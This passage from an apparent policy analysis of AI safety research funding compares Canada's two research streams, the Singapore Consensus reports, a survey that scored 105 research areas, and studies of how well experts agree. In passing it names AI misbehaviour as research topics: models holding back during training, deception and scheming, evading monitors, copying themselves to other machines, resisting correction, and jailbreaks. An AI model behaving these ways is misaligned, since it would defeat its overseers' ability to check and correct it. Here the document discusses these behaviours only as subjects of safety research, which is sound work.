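Much less is public about the NRC's stream. The best source is Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing to help the minister answer questions in Parliament. By late 2025 the institute had started 13 government-directed projects, on subjects including detecting deepfakes, automating work safely with robots, the risks of autonomous AI agents, and benchmarks for AI models. The ministry did not disclose the projects' names, their budgets, the scientists in charge or who reviewed the plans.

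In its official statements, the government does not say who picks the topics. At the launch, it said the NRC would work on direct government priorities, such as cybersecurity, and on projects with other countries' safety institutes. Presumably the ministry's office chooses the topics with the NRC, perhaps after other departments say what they need.

Canada's institute has contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to tests led by Singapore and Britain of how AI models behave in different languages. It also leads the international network's research on synthetic content with Australia, and published an agenda for that work in July 2025. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* describes joint testing with other countries as part of the government-directed stream, but does not identify the NRC's part in it.

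The NRC's own publications add little. The National Research Council of Canada's *Departmental Plan 2025–26* (2025) includes a project to detect and watermark AI-generated text in Indigenous languages, so that learners can recognise fraudulent teaching materials. This is a good example of a problem that a government might care about and an AI company would probably overlook. The NRC does not link the project to the institute, so it is unclear whether it is one of the 13.

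Some secrecy would be reasonable for cybersecurity projects, but it seems unnecessary for the titles of studies on robot safety or benchmarks, and publishing them would help scientists. A university group planning a proposal on AI agents can't currently check whether the NRC is already doing the same work. The NRC's representative on CIFAR's council could warn the council about an overlap, but only after somebody had spent weeks writing the proposal.

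### How much of it is alignment research

Judging by their short descriptions, at least two of CIFAR's first ten grants concern alignment. One is Bengio's, and the other is for work on aligning AI systems with human values. Together they come to C$200,000, or about 6% of the C$3.4 million awarded through CIFAR's own calls. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because CKOM, a regional news site, mentioned work on AI agents among the ten, and some of the 2026 projects may also involve alignment.

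Alignment's share of the money CIFAR has announced rises to a little over a quarter when the four projects funded through Britain's Alignment Project are included. *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) put Canada's contribution at up to C$1 million. Most of Canada's identifiable alignment funding therefore went to scientists who applied to a British fund with a British list of problems.

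No such estimate is possible for the NRC. Of the four subjects the ministry named, only one, the risks of autonomous agents, is close to alignment. The ministry's three research priorities for 2025–26 were assessing risk, studying how AI systems work and interact with the world, and finding new ways to make them safer. Alignment research would fit under the third, but so would other safety work, such as building a better filter for abusive images.

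Most of the remaining work concerns harms that people already suffer or soon could, such as fraud, disinformation, bias and breaches of privacy. These are proper subjects for public research. They are also easier to explain to a minister, and other public bodies, such as courts and police forces, have their own reasons to fund some of the research.

### Problems that neither stream has to cover

Giving Canada's ministries their own stream makes it easier for CIFAR to leave its calls for proposals open. A ministry that needs to know by spring whether a deepfake detector works can't wait for a professor to become interested in the question. If ministries had to use the same fund as scientists, they would be tempted to narrow its calls until they got the research they needed.

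Openness doesn't ensure that anyone will take up a particular problem, even if both streams work as intended. One example is how to tell whether a model is holding back during training, which is the largest gap in AISI's safety case for debate. No Canadian ministry runs a service that obviously depends on the answer, so none is likely to ask the NRC for it. A Canadian scientist could propose the problem to CIFAR, but the one-year grant and the large weight on societal impact might lead them to choose something with quicker results.

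With C$10 million a year for AI safety, Canada cannot cover every problem and could sensibly specialise. It has two official languages, many Indigenous ones and strong AI institutes, so research on dialects and on evidence in court may be a better use of its money than a smaller version of Britain's programme. Contributing to a foreign fund that listed neglected problems was also an efficient way to cover alignment, but AISI does not expect to run a similar programme in 2026, and Canada has not announced a replacement.

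The institute's office oversees the agenda for both streams, so it is best placed to notice what neither covers. Once a year it could compare its two lists of projects with the problem lists published abroad, choose one or two gaps, and ask CIFAR to run a small, targeted call for proposals on them. If this took C$1 million a year, most of CIFAR's budget would still be open to scientists' own ideas.

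The ministry's agreement with CIFAR does not require anyone to look for gaps. Under the agreement, the programme is expected to produce scientific knowledge and skills, bring institutions together, inform policymakers, train and keep specialists, and pass on what it learns. CIFAR could do all of this without funding any alignment projects.

### Evaluation and new money

No independent evaluation of either stream is publicly available. CIFAR's annual review counts 12 projects, more than 55 experts and C$2.4 million. These figures measure activity rather than results, and the review was published before the first one-year grants had finished. The NRC's auditors completed an evaluation of its digital technologies centre in May 2025, when the institute was six months old and had produced little.

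By June 2025 the political mood had shifted from safety towards adoption, and one of CIFAR's programme directors publicly called the change worrying. The institute kept its remit, and in June 2026 a new national AI strategy promised it another C$50 million, equal to its original budget. The same strategy set aside C$130 million for turning AI research into businesses, according to *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026).

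The law firm Blakes says in *Canada's AI for All Strategy* that the new money is for technical research, model evaluations and monitoring emerging risks. Evaluations and monitoring sound more like government-directed work than scientists' own projects, so the balance could shift away from CIFAR. Published accounts of the strategy do not show how the money is split between the streams, and Darpan Magazine (2026) described the strategy as light on timelines and details.

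If more of the money does go to the NRC, it will arrive during deep cuts. The National Research Council of Canada's *Departmental Plan 2026–2027* (2026) sets out savings of C$95 million in the first year, rising to C$191 million by 2028–29, and the loss of about 510 posts. The NRC's priorities are defence, housing, industrial growth, and support for academic and business partners. It plans research on trustworthy AI for health, defence and public safety, mainly on encryption, data checks and ways to compute without exposing private information. The plan's chapters on science do not mention the institute. These changes largely spare university scientists with CIFAR grants, but a small AI safety team at the NRC would have to compete for staff with projects on drones and prefabricated houses.

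A new international organisation could also change the NRC's remit. In September 2026, Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, said he had talked to other governments about creating an organisation to tackle AI safety, as CP24 reported in *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). It might take over some of the joint testing that Canada now counts as government-directed research, or ask Canada to do more of it.

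## The Singapore Consensus and agreement among researchers worldwide

The International AI Safety Report, which guided Canada's early topics, sums up what researchers know about AI risks, but a funder also needs to know what researchers should study next. Singapore has twice gathered more than 100 people from companies, universities, governments and charities to agree on research priorities. The meetings produced Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues' *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) and Casper, Mindermann and colleagues' *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

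Both reports came out of a consensus conference, a meeting at which experts revise a shared text until they can broadly accept it. Unlike a survey, a conference lets people hear one another's reasons and change their minds. It also gives whoever writes the first draft a lot of influence, because someone who dislikes one paragraph of a long report has little reason to delay the rest.

### Who wrote the reports and what agreement meant

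A planning committee of eight wrote the first draft in 2025. They were Bengio and Tegan Maharaj of Mila, Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley, Max Tegmark of MIT, Luke Ong of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. They drew on the International AI Safety Report and 13 other sets of priorities, including those of AISI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants from 11 countries then commented in writing and at a conference on 26 April 2025, and the writers revised the text several times.

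The 2026 edition updates the first and followed much the same process, centred on a two-day meeting in May. All eight committee members stayed on, and six more joined. The new members included Lee Wan Sie of the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singapore government agency that helped run both exercises; Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies; and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab. One of the three lead writers came from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation.

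The organisers do not explain in either edition how they chose whom to invite, but the contributors include people who seldom sign the same document. The 2026 list has staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, as well as Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, four Chinese companies that had no one on the 2025 list. Officials from the AI safety institutes of Britain, Japan and South Korea also contributed, as did researchers from a Chinese state institute for information technology. Neither list has anyone from the US federal government.

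Contributors took part as individuals, so the report commits neither Huawei nor OpenAI to anything. The organisers report no vote, no threshold of support and no record of who objected to what. A listed contributor may agree with every paragraph or may only have attended and sent a few comments. To assess risks that have not yet occurred, Bengio and colleagues recommend the Delphi method, in which experts typically give anonymous judgements over several rounds. If the organisers had used it on their own list of topics, they could have said how many contributors supported each one.

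The reports include several committee members' own ideas as examples of useful research. These include Bengio's Scientist AI, work from Tegmark's group on how reliably weaker AI systems can oversee stronger ones, and "assistance games", a framework Russell helped develop in which an AI system must work out what its user wants. Researchers this prominent will have worked on much that deserves funding. But the reports don't rank the research they describe, so a reader may take a named example as a recommendation.

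### From three areas to four

The 2025 edition sorts technical research into three areas, all of which include alignment research. Risk assessment means measuring how likely and how severe a harm is, for example by testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it, and checking that it does so. Control covers monitoring a system in use and intervening when it misbehaves.

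The Singapore Consensus originally gave societal resilience, which means preparing for harms that nobody managed to prevent, a single paragraph at the end of its control chapter. In 2026 it became a fourth area, because a growing number of incidents had convinced the writers that prevention was not enough. The new chapter combines material from the control chapter on tracking AI models and AI-generated content with new material, such as a section on the institutions that society will need once AI agents trade and negotiate with one another. A companion report adds ten principles for managing agents, such as giving each one only the access it needs.

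The main 2026 report has no entries on some topics that the 2025 edition covered. One 2025 entry covered corrigibility, which means that a system lets authorised people correct it or shut it down, and the theory of how idealised agents reason. The 2025 edition also had a section on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to test whether safety methods catch it. The 2026 report gives no reason for removing these topics. The contributors may now consider them less important, or an editor may have needed the space, and someone deciding whether to fund a corrigibility project would want to know which.

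### Scalable oversight in both editions

Most of the wording on scalable oversight, the field that includes AISI's work on debate, is the same in both editions, which are a year apart. Both describe giving a weaker overseer more computing power, or having strong systems debate each other, and warn that these methods may not work on superhuman systems. Both call for better debate protocols and for oversight that stays reliable when errors are systematic. This overlaps heavily with AISI's problem list, but the overlap is weak independent support for the list because the first committee drew partly on AISI's priorities.

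Casper and colleagues add that nobody has verified the alignment of the AI systems that act as overseers. They call this a core research gap that matters more as companies use AI to check the safety of other AI. Citing Ren and colleagues' work on safetywashing, they also warn that better oversight methods could help companies build systems "beyond what can be reliably monitored by real humans". The 2025 edition's entry on the subject did not include this warning. It also described combining several control methods and estimating their joint chance of success as "promising", a word that the new edition drops.

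These additions are more useful to a funder than the headings. An official could use them to require each oversight project to test its AI overseer for misalignment and explain why its method would do more than help a company train a stronger model. NSF's call required applicants to show a direct route to safety, but had no requirement this specific. The text still doesn't indicate whether scalable oversight deserves more money than other areas, such as interpretability.

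### Priorities by policy area

The 2026 edition opens with a summary for policymakers, which regroups the research under seven problems a government might recognise. For each problem, the summary explains what is at stake and lists the research that experts consider most urgent.

| Policy area | Examples of priorities |
|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Harder tests of AI's hacking ability; faster repair of software flaws |
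| Biological and chemical security | Studies of how much a model helps a would-be attacker; screening of DNA orders |
| Child safety and image-based abuse | Filters for training data; safeguards that survive later changes to a model |
| Mental health and consumer protection | Ways to stop models reinforcing harmful beliefs; trials of effects on mental health |
| AI agents in the economy | Confining agents to controlled environments; testing groups of agents together |
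| Open-weight models, which anyone can download | Retraining a model for harm before release, to see what it could do; removing dangerous knowledge durably |
| Loss of control and automated AI development | Tests that work even when a model recognises them; checks on AI systems that supervise other AI |

An official working on child protection can find the relevant research here without learning the field's jargon. Most alignment research comes under loss of control, though some is in the sections on mental health and agents. By a rough count, there are 35 priorities, plus five that cut across every area, such as shared reporting of incidents.

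For child safety, the writers add that the science is comparatively mature and that the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users can't easily remove. A funder can act on this advice, because it suggests that another grant for detecting abusive images may achieve less than paying someone to write and promote a common standard.

### Testing the list with £10 million

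Suppose the officials running a £10 million safety fund want to use the 2026 edition to decide which of five proposals to reject: a proof about an idealised debate, a trial of whether chatbots worsen depression, a tool for screening DNA orders, a watermark for AI-generated video, and a safety guarantee for a device that sets insulin doses.

Based on the Singapore Consensus, the officials could reject only the insulin device. The report covers only general-purpose AI and excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars, a limit that would also rule out several projects in NSF's safety programme. It also excludes research on AI policy and research that makes AI "merely more powerful". The other four proposals all match something on its list. The officials might rate the watermark lower, because the report describes standardisation as the largest barrier there too, but that would be their own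 inference.

Limiting the fund to alignment would exclude the DNA tool and probably the trial, but the officials would have made that choice themselves. The report would give them little help with borderline cases because its working definition of alignment, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", could also describe much of software engineering.

Spreading the money evenly would not work either. Split across 35 priorities, £10 million comes to about £286,000 each, well below the average Alignment Project grant of roughly £450,000. At that average, the fund could pay for 22 projects, so at least 13 priorities would get nothing, and the report does not rank the priorities to show which those should be.

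The Singapore Consensus also contains no cost estimates. Chips that can prove what software they are running would take specialist engineers years to develop, while a graduate student could make progress on some questions about how people use chatbots. The document lists both kinds of work in the same way. It doesn't assign tasks to particular institutions either, so any government can reasonably assume that another will pay for the work it doesn't fund itself.

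There are a few hints about timing, such as that better tests for dangerous capabilities "may be critical on the timescale of several months". The Alignment Project took about five months just to get from its application deadline to announcing the winners, so a government that wanted to meet that timescale would have to give the work to its own institute or use a much faster grant.

The reports are more useful for comparing one country's research with another's. They define validation as checking that a system's goals meet people's needs, and verification as checking that the system meets its specification. If British and Korean officials both used these definitions, they could compare their grants and notice if both countries were funding verification and neither was funding validation. Officials from Singapore's media authority argue in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article for the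 OECD, that this kind of common language would help Southeast Asian countries coordinate their research.

An official can also use the report to defend a programme politically. If a minister asks why public money is going to research on AI escaping human control, the official can answer that experts from rival companies and rival states thought the subject worth studying. That could keep a small programme from looking like one adviser's personal interest. But the same answer would defend a grant for any of the 35 priorities, so it does not help the official choose between them.

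### The price of agreement

The best defence of such a broad list is that researchers might not have agreed on a narrower one. Bengio and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report's finding that some experts consider loss of control within the next several years implausible, while others consider it likely. Both groups can agree that better evidence would be useful, but they would struggle to agree on whether loss of control should take priority over child safety, because that depends on how likely they think it is.

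A ranking would also affect companies and countries unequally. A report that put the dangers of open-weight models first would be harder on Alibaba, which publishes many of its models, than on Anthropic, which does not. The writers could keep both companies involved by leaving out a ranking. The contributors' agreement is some evidence, particularly on points that are inconvenient for companies. For example, staff of several leading developers contributed to a report that warns that AI companies are handing oversight to systems whose alignment nobody has checked.

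The objection is that a list that excludes so little sets no priorities. The Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the web page that introduces the first report, describes a key goal of the conference as "identifying and prioritising" areas of research. The participants identified areas, but Casper and colleagues admit in their conclusion that contributors do not all agree on priorities.

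This objection seems right for anyone who has to divide a budget, but the organisers could have met it while keeping the broad list. They had more than 100 experts together for two days and could have asked each to divide an imaginary £10 million among the topics in private, then published the totals by region and type of employer. Nobody would have had to endorse the result, and a funder could have seen whether Chinese and American contributors, or companies and universities, had different priorities. Other groups have gone further. One survey scored 105 research areas, and groups in astronomy have produced ranked lists tied to budgets.

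### Looking for money that followed the list

No funder appears to have said publicly that it used either edition to allocate money. Singapore is the most likely to have used one. In January 2026 it announced a national AI research plan worth more than S$1 billion. *Singapore invests over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026), from the digital development ministry (MDDI), lists responsible AI and resource-efficient AI among the priorities. But both were priorities well before the first conference. The Civil Service College's *Powering Up AI Research in Singapore* traces them to a 2021–2022 report for the country's National Research Foundation. The minister, Josephine Teo, mentioned the Consensus when launching the plan, and said in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore AI Research Week* that the government was still assessing whether a second conference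 was needed.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for proposals, *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, comes close to the £10 million test. It commits its whole budget to multi-agent safety, the study of what goes wrong when many AI systems interact. The funders expect companies to solve some of the problems for commercial reasons and want to pay for those that would otherwise "fall through the gaps". This is a reason for choosing one topic over others, and the Consensus does not give one.

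The Consensus may still have had some influence on the call. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists ARIA, Schmidt Sciences and Google DeepMind among the call's backers, and all three had staff at the 2025 conference. The call also cites some of the same research on multi-agent risks as the 2026 edition. But the funders and the report's writers are just as likely to have read the same papers.

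The clearest parallel with government action is in diplomacy. Both editions argue that companies and countries should share information about serious AI incidents, as aircraft manufacturers do about accidents. In October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot scheme for reporting such incidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Wong may have got the idea elsewhere. Still, broad agreement is more useful for a proposal like this than for a grant programme, because other governments only have to accept that sharing reports is worthwhile, not decide what research to cut.

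## A survey that scored 105 research areas

An earlier survey ranked research areas, which the experts who met in Singapore did not do. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers to score 105 areas of AI safety and security, from debate to the protection of datacentres, and combined the answers into a single ranking. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published the survey for funders and suggested that Congress and agencies such as NSF fund the areas at the top.

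Surveys like this are a form of expert elicitation, which means collecting and combining experts' judgements by a fixed procedure. Unlike a conference report, a scored survey gives each topic a number, and readers can check how many people scored it.

### Two questions and a product

O'Brien and colleagues took their first list of topics largely from a 2024 review of unsolved problems with language models, then revised it with about 15 specialists. They kept to technical work on AI models and their immediate surroundings, and left out policy and social research. They invited 515 researchers, starting with lead authors whose papers they considered good examples of each area. About one in ten (53) replied between December 2024 and March 2025.

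Respondents chose the categories they knew about and rated the areas within them. For each area they marked their agreement with two statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
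- **Tractability:** an extra investment of about $10 million over the next two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements".

An area's "promise" is its mean importance multiplied by its mean tractability, so the highest possible score is 25. Twenty-nine areas are unranked because they had fewer than three ratings for importance or for tractability. The table shows the top six of the remaining 76 and a few lower-ranked ones, with the number of ratings in brackets.

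| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing what models know about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
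| 5 | Testing models' hacking skills | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Finding abilities that a model hides or nobody has measured | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 32 | Debate | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) | 14.35 |
| 44 | Controlling access to a model's weights | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
| 45 | Building AI systems whose safety can be verified | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) | 13.06 |
| 76 | Mathematics of how training finds a solution | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

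Most of the top-ranked areas are about finding out what AI systems can do, and six of the top ten are tests for dangerous abilities. Research on groups of interacting agents also ranked high, with all six of its areas in the top 18. The Cooperative AI Foundation later chose the same subject for its $10 million fund.

Nine areas scored at least 4 for importance but much lower for tractability. Most are about security, such as protecting a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) from theft, checking the hardware and software supply chain, and stopping a model from copying itself to another computer. Access control tied for third on importance alone but ranked 44th on promise. Two others are about how language models reason internally and how to extract knowledge stored in a model.

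This may be the survey's most useful finding for a government. A charity with $10 million can pay for a new set of tests, but it would struggle to secure a supply chain that runs through dozens of companies. For these problems, O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years, which few funders other than governments could afford.

### Theory at the bottom

All four areas on the mathematics of deep learning finished in the bottom nine. The lowest two concern optimisers and the solutions they reach, which is close to the subject of the Stanford project that Britain chose to fund.

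Only three people rated each of those four areas, so the result shows little about the field's opinion. The evidence on other theoretical work is better. Formal verification had 11 ratings and came 54th. Embedded agency, the study of how an agent can reason about a world it is part of, also had 11 and came 59th. Ten or eleven people rated the use of control theory in AI safety, which came 72nd. Theory about how to evaluate AI was the exception, ranking higher at 24th with at least 15 ratings on each question.

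### How one answer could change the ranking

The top area's importance score is the average of three ratings, all 5, and its promise is 5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25. If one of the three ratings had been 3, the average would have been 4.33 and the promise about 18.4, which would have put the area sixth.

Six of the top ten areas received only three or four ratings of importance each, so a funder shouldn't give much weight to the difference between first place and fifth, or probably between first and fifteenth. The results for monitoring agents and finding hidden abilities are more reliable, because more people rated these areas and gave similar scores. All 16 people who rated finding hidden abilities answered both questions, and their scores had the lowest variance that O'Brien and colleagues reported.

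The published list of the 15 "most promising" areas also contains a mistake. O'Brien and colleagues state that an area had to average at least 4 on both questions to qualify. Safety in multi-agent interactions (3.86) and how language models reason (3.50) are on the list even though they averaged below 4 for tractability. In the full results, 15 areas qualify, but the list omits two of them, transparency and communication between agents (ranked 16th) and designing AI to serve people with different values (ranked 19th). The mistake is small, but a funder who used the list as a cut-off would have wrongly rejected those two areas.

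The gaps in the survey's coverage are larger. No area in fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy or the safety of systems other than language models received enough ratings to be ranked. Respondents also suggested 16 research directions missing from the original list.

These gaps show up in the Singapore test case, where officials with £10 million had to choose among five proposals. The survey has a score for only one of them, the proof about debate. The watermark and the insulin device fall in areas with too few ratings, and the list has no clear place for the DNA-screening tool or the trial on depression.

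### What the wording favoured

The tractability question favours evaluation over theory because it is about measurable progress within two years. With $10 million, a team of 20 could spend two years writing tests of whether AI agents can break into company networks, and anyone could then count the tests and see how models scored. Twenty mathematicians with the same money might come to understand debate much better without proving a theorem, and they might need ten years. An expert who thought both projects equally worthwhile should still give the mathematicians a lower score on this question.

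O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions put long-term and expensive research at a disadvantage. They chose the figures to help funders who had to decide soon, which is reasonable. But this means the low scores for theory mostly show that respondents did not expect quick results from it, and can't settle whether Britain was right to fund it.

The importance question has a different problem because its threshold of 100 deaths does not distinguish a serious industrial accident from the permanent loss of human control over AI. Two respondents could both answer 5 for an area when one thinks it would prevent the accident and the other thinks it would prevent the loss of control. Anyone mainly worried about the worst outcomes would want a question that separates the two.

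Neither question covers how the research might affect AI capabilities. One respondent worried that research in the top-ranked area, forecasting new abilities, could also help developers build stronger systems and cancel out the benefit to safety. NSF's scope rule would at least have made applicants explain how such a project served safety directly. Respondents also didn't say whether companies would do the work anyway. AI companies already test their own models for dangerous abilities. O'Brien and colleagues argue that this work is still underfunded relative to its importance, but a government's best use of the next $10 million also depends on what companies will do without government funding.

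### Experts rating their own fields

Respondents rated areas they knew well, and many had probably been invited because they had published in them. They had a reason to score those areas generously, since their answers could influence where money went. Even without that incentive, people tend to work on problems they think are important. Because the survey was anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether respondents favored their own areas.

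Of the 53 respondents, 52 found at least one area both important and tractable. This seems a weak signal, though the paper describes it as a strong one. Few researchers would say that their whole field was either unimportant or unable to use $10 million.

The theorists who rated the mathematics of deep learning had chosen that category themselves, but they gave two of its areas an average of 2 for importance. This is some evidence that raters weren't simply favoring their own fields out of self-interest.

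A more serious problem is that different people rated different areas. If a cybersecurity specialist gives access control a 5 and an interpretability researcher gives circuit analysis a 3, neither has compared the two areas, and the gap may only mean that one of them rates more harshly. The ranking treats the scores as if the same person had given both.

A government could reduce both problems by asking some people who work in each area and some from neighbouring fields to rate it, and publishing the two averages separately. O'Brien and colleagues had hoped for more responses and suggest paying people next time. Paying 200 experts £250 each would cost £50,000, or 0.5% of a £10 million fund.

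Average scores can also hide disagreement. Raters disagreed most about building AI systems whose safety can be verified, an area that includes Dalrymple's approach at ARIA. The 12 raters' scores for its tractability were more spread out than if half had given it a 5 and half a 2. A fund that followed the averages would have passed over this area. ARPA-E's directors might have looked at it first, because they liked proposals that divided their reviewers.

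### A method from health research

Health researchers have a more developed way of scoring priorities, named after the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI). A panel of 15 experts designed it between 2005 and 2007 with money from the World Bank, according to *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*. Governments, funders and international bodies have since used it in more than 200 published studies, according to *Improving equity in respiratory disease outcomes in Africa using data-driven tools*.

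The organisers first specify the health problem, the people who should benefit, how soon the research should have an effect, and whether the funder wants safe or risky investments. They also choose the scoring criteria. Experts then propose research questions, the organisers merge duplicates, and experts score each question against each criterion.

The usual criteria are whether researchers can answer the question ethically, whether the answer would lead to an effective treatment or programme, whether health services could deliver and afford it, how much disease it could prevent, and whether the benefits would be shared fairly. In *Setting Research Priorities to Reduce Almost One Million Deaths from Birth Asphyxia*, which concerns babies deprived of oxygen during birth, experts answered simple questions about each criterion. "Yes" counted as 1, "no" as 0 and "undecided" as 0.5, and experts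 who did not know enough left the answer blank.

Suppose ten experts consider whether a question is answerable. Six say yes, two are undecided, one says no and one leaves a blank. The score is (6 + 2 × 0.5) / 9 = 0.78. The blank is left out, so a question doesn't lose marks for being unfamiliar. People outside the research, such as patients or officials, can then weight the criteria, and the final score is the weighted average of the question's scores on each criterion.

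The main benefit for alignment would be that a funder could see why something scored badly. A proof about debate might get 0.4 for being answerable within the time allowed and 0.9 for how much harm it could prevent. A government prepared to take risks could give the second criterion more weight. O'Brien and colleagues' tractability score combines difficulty, speed, cost and ease of measurement, so a reader can't separate them. If outsiders set the weights, specialists would judge the science and other people would decide what it was for, as Weinberg wanted.

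Users of the method can also set a longer horizon. *Global research priorities to accelerate programming to improve early childhood development* used ten years. In *Mental health and disability research priorities and capacity needs in Ghana*, participants scored the questions and separately indicated whether each belonged to the next five years or later. An alignment survey could easily do the same, so that theory would no longer score lower just because it takes longer.

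CHNRI has some of the same weaknesses as the AI survey, though. For the early childhood exercise, the organisers asked 348 experts for ideas and 74 replied. That response rate is about twice that of O'Brien and colleagues, but most of the people asked still didn't reply. In *Setting research priorities for global respiratory medicine*, 35 investigators submitted 37 ideas, and the organisers invited the same 35 to help score them, along with 30 colleagues from their teams. The method makes experts' opinions easier to inspect, but the final score still measures their collective optimism. To show that the method works, someone would have to check years later whether research on the high-scoring questions had done more good than research on the low-scoring ones.

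### How far experts agree on a good proposal

Averaging opinions helps most when experts share some idea of what good research looks like. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested for such agreement among ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. They mainly wanted to find out whether AI models could judge research proposals, but first they needed to know how well people agreed with one another.

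An AI model wrote 135 short proposals for experiments in groups of three, with the proposals in each group addressing the same question. Four researchers independently scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, whom that researcher had not talked to.

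Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone did not increase agreement, which was 49% overall afterwards. Agreement was 68% when a researcher had discussed the proposals and reported strong confidence in the result. It was 83% when that researcher had also scored the two proposals at least two points apart, but this figure comes from fewer than 20 comparisons.

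For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher saw a large difference between the two proposals. They estimate that other researchers would agree with that researcher's choice 77% of the time. Experts can apparently tell that some proposals are clearly better than others, but they often disagree about the rest.

Real reviewers may do better than 53%. Each researcher had about six minutes to score a proposal alone and four to discuss it, and a reader commenting on *TASTE* doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. The proposals also came from a single AI model, which had already discarded its weaker ideas, so they may have been closer in quality than the applications a government receives. But reviewers of medical grants often disagree too, even though they have more time and real proposals.

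The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique would work on other models | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
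| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the original question | 5% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

A funder can reduce many of these disagreements. Clearer proposals and more reading time would prevent much of the misreading and confusion. Publishing the weight of each criterion, as CIFAR does in Canada, should reduce the 21% that came from reviewers weighing the same qualities differently. Published weights would not settle a disagreement between two reviewers who expect different results from an experiment, but that disagreement may be a reason to fund the experiment, particularly if it is cheap.

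These results make the small numbers of raters in O'Brien and colleagues' survey more worrying. Judging a research area is a different task from judging a proposal, and experts may agree more about areas. But if they agree only slightly more, replacing the three people who rated the top area could easily have put a different area first.

A government can't yet avoid the problem by asking AI to choose. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. It reached 60% only at maximum reasoning effort and scored 48% at low effort. No other model did clearly better than chance. Changing the order of the two proposals shifted a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also tended to give too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, even though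 they were instructed not to.

### When AI does better than experts' ideas

AI has done much better where success is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten problems to reduce in other models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip and checked the result against public benchmarks. It then tried to improve its score.

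Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat the researchers' methods and also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

Chen and colleagues suggest that agents like these may not need guidance from experienced researchers. This applies to choosing a method after somebody has chosen the problem and a way to measure it. The comparison is also between the agents' best methods and what people achieved in a working day, and a scientist with a two-year grant might do much better. But the agents' work is cheap to repeat, so a government has less reason to pay a team for two years to lower a score that an agent could lower in an afternoon.

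Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had benchmarks, so their study does not test whether experts can tell which problems matter. They contrast these failures with harder tasks, such as scalable oversight and finding out what a model knows, where a flawed method could fool the people checking it. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a post from November 2026, frmsaul argues that even if AI takes over every task with a clear score, people will still have to decide which scores are worth improving. Some questions, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, may never have a good score.

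When respondents to the 2025 survey estimated what $10 million could achieve, agents could not yet do this kind of research, so some of the tractability scores are probably out of date. Evaluation may deserve its high rank even more now, because once researchers have built a reliable test for a failure, agents can start looking for ways to reduce it. Before paying for a new method to reduce a failure that already has a benchmark, a funder could give the problem to an automated researcher for a week and ask applicants to show what they would add to the result.

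## Astronomy's decadal surveys and their ranked lists

Every ten years, American astronomers fit their top choices into a budget, which the researchers who scored 105 areas of AI safety did not have to do. In this exercise, called a decadal survey, the astronomers agree which large telescopes and space missions the US government should pay for next and roughly what each will cost. They work through the National Academies, a private institution that advises the government on science.

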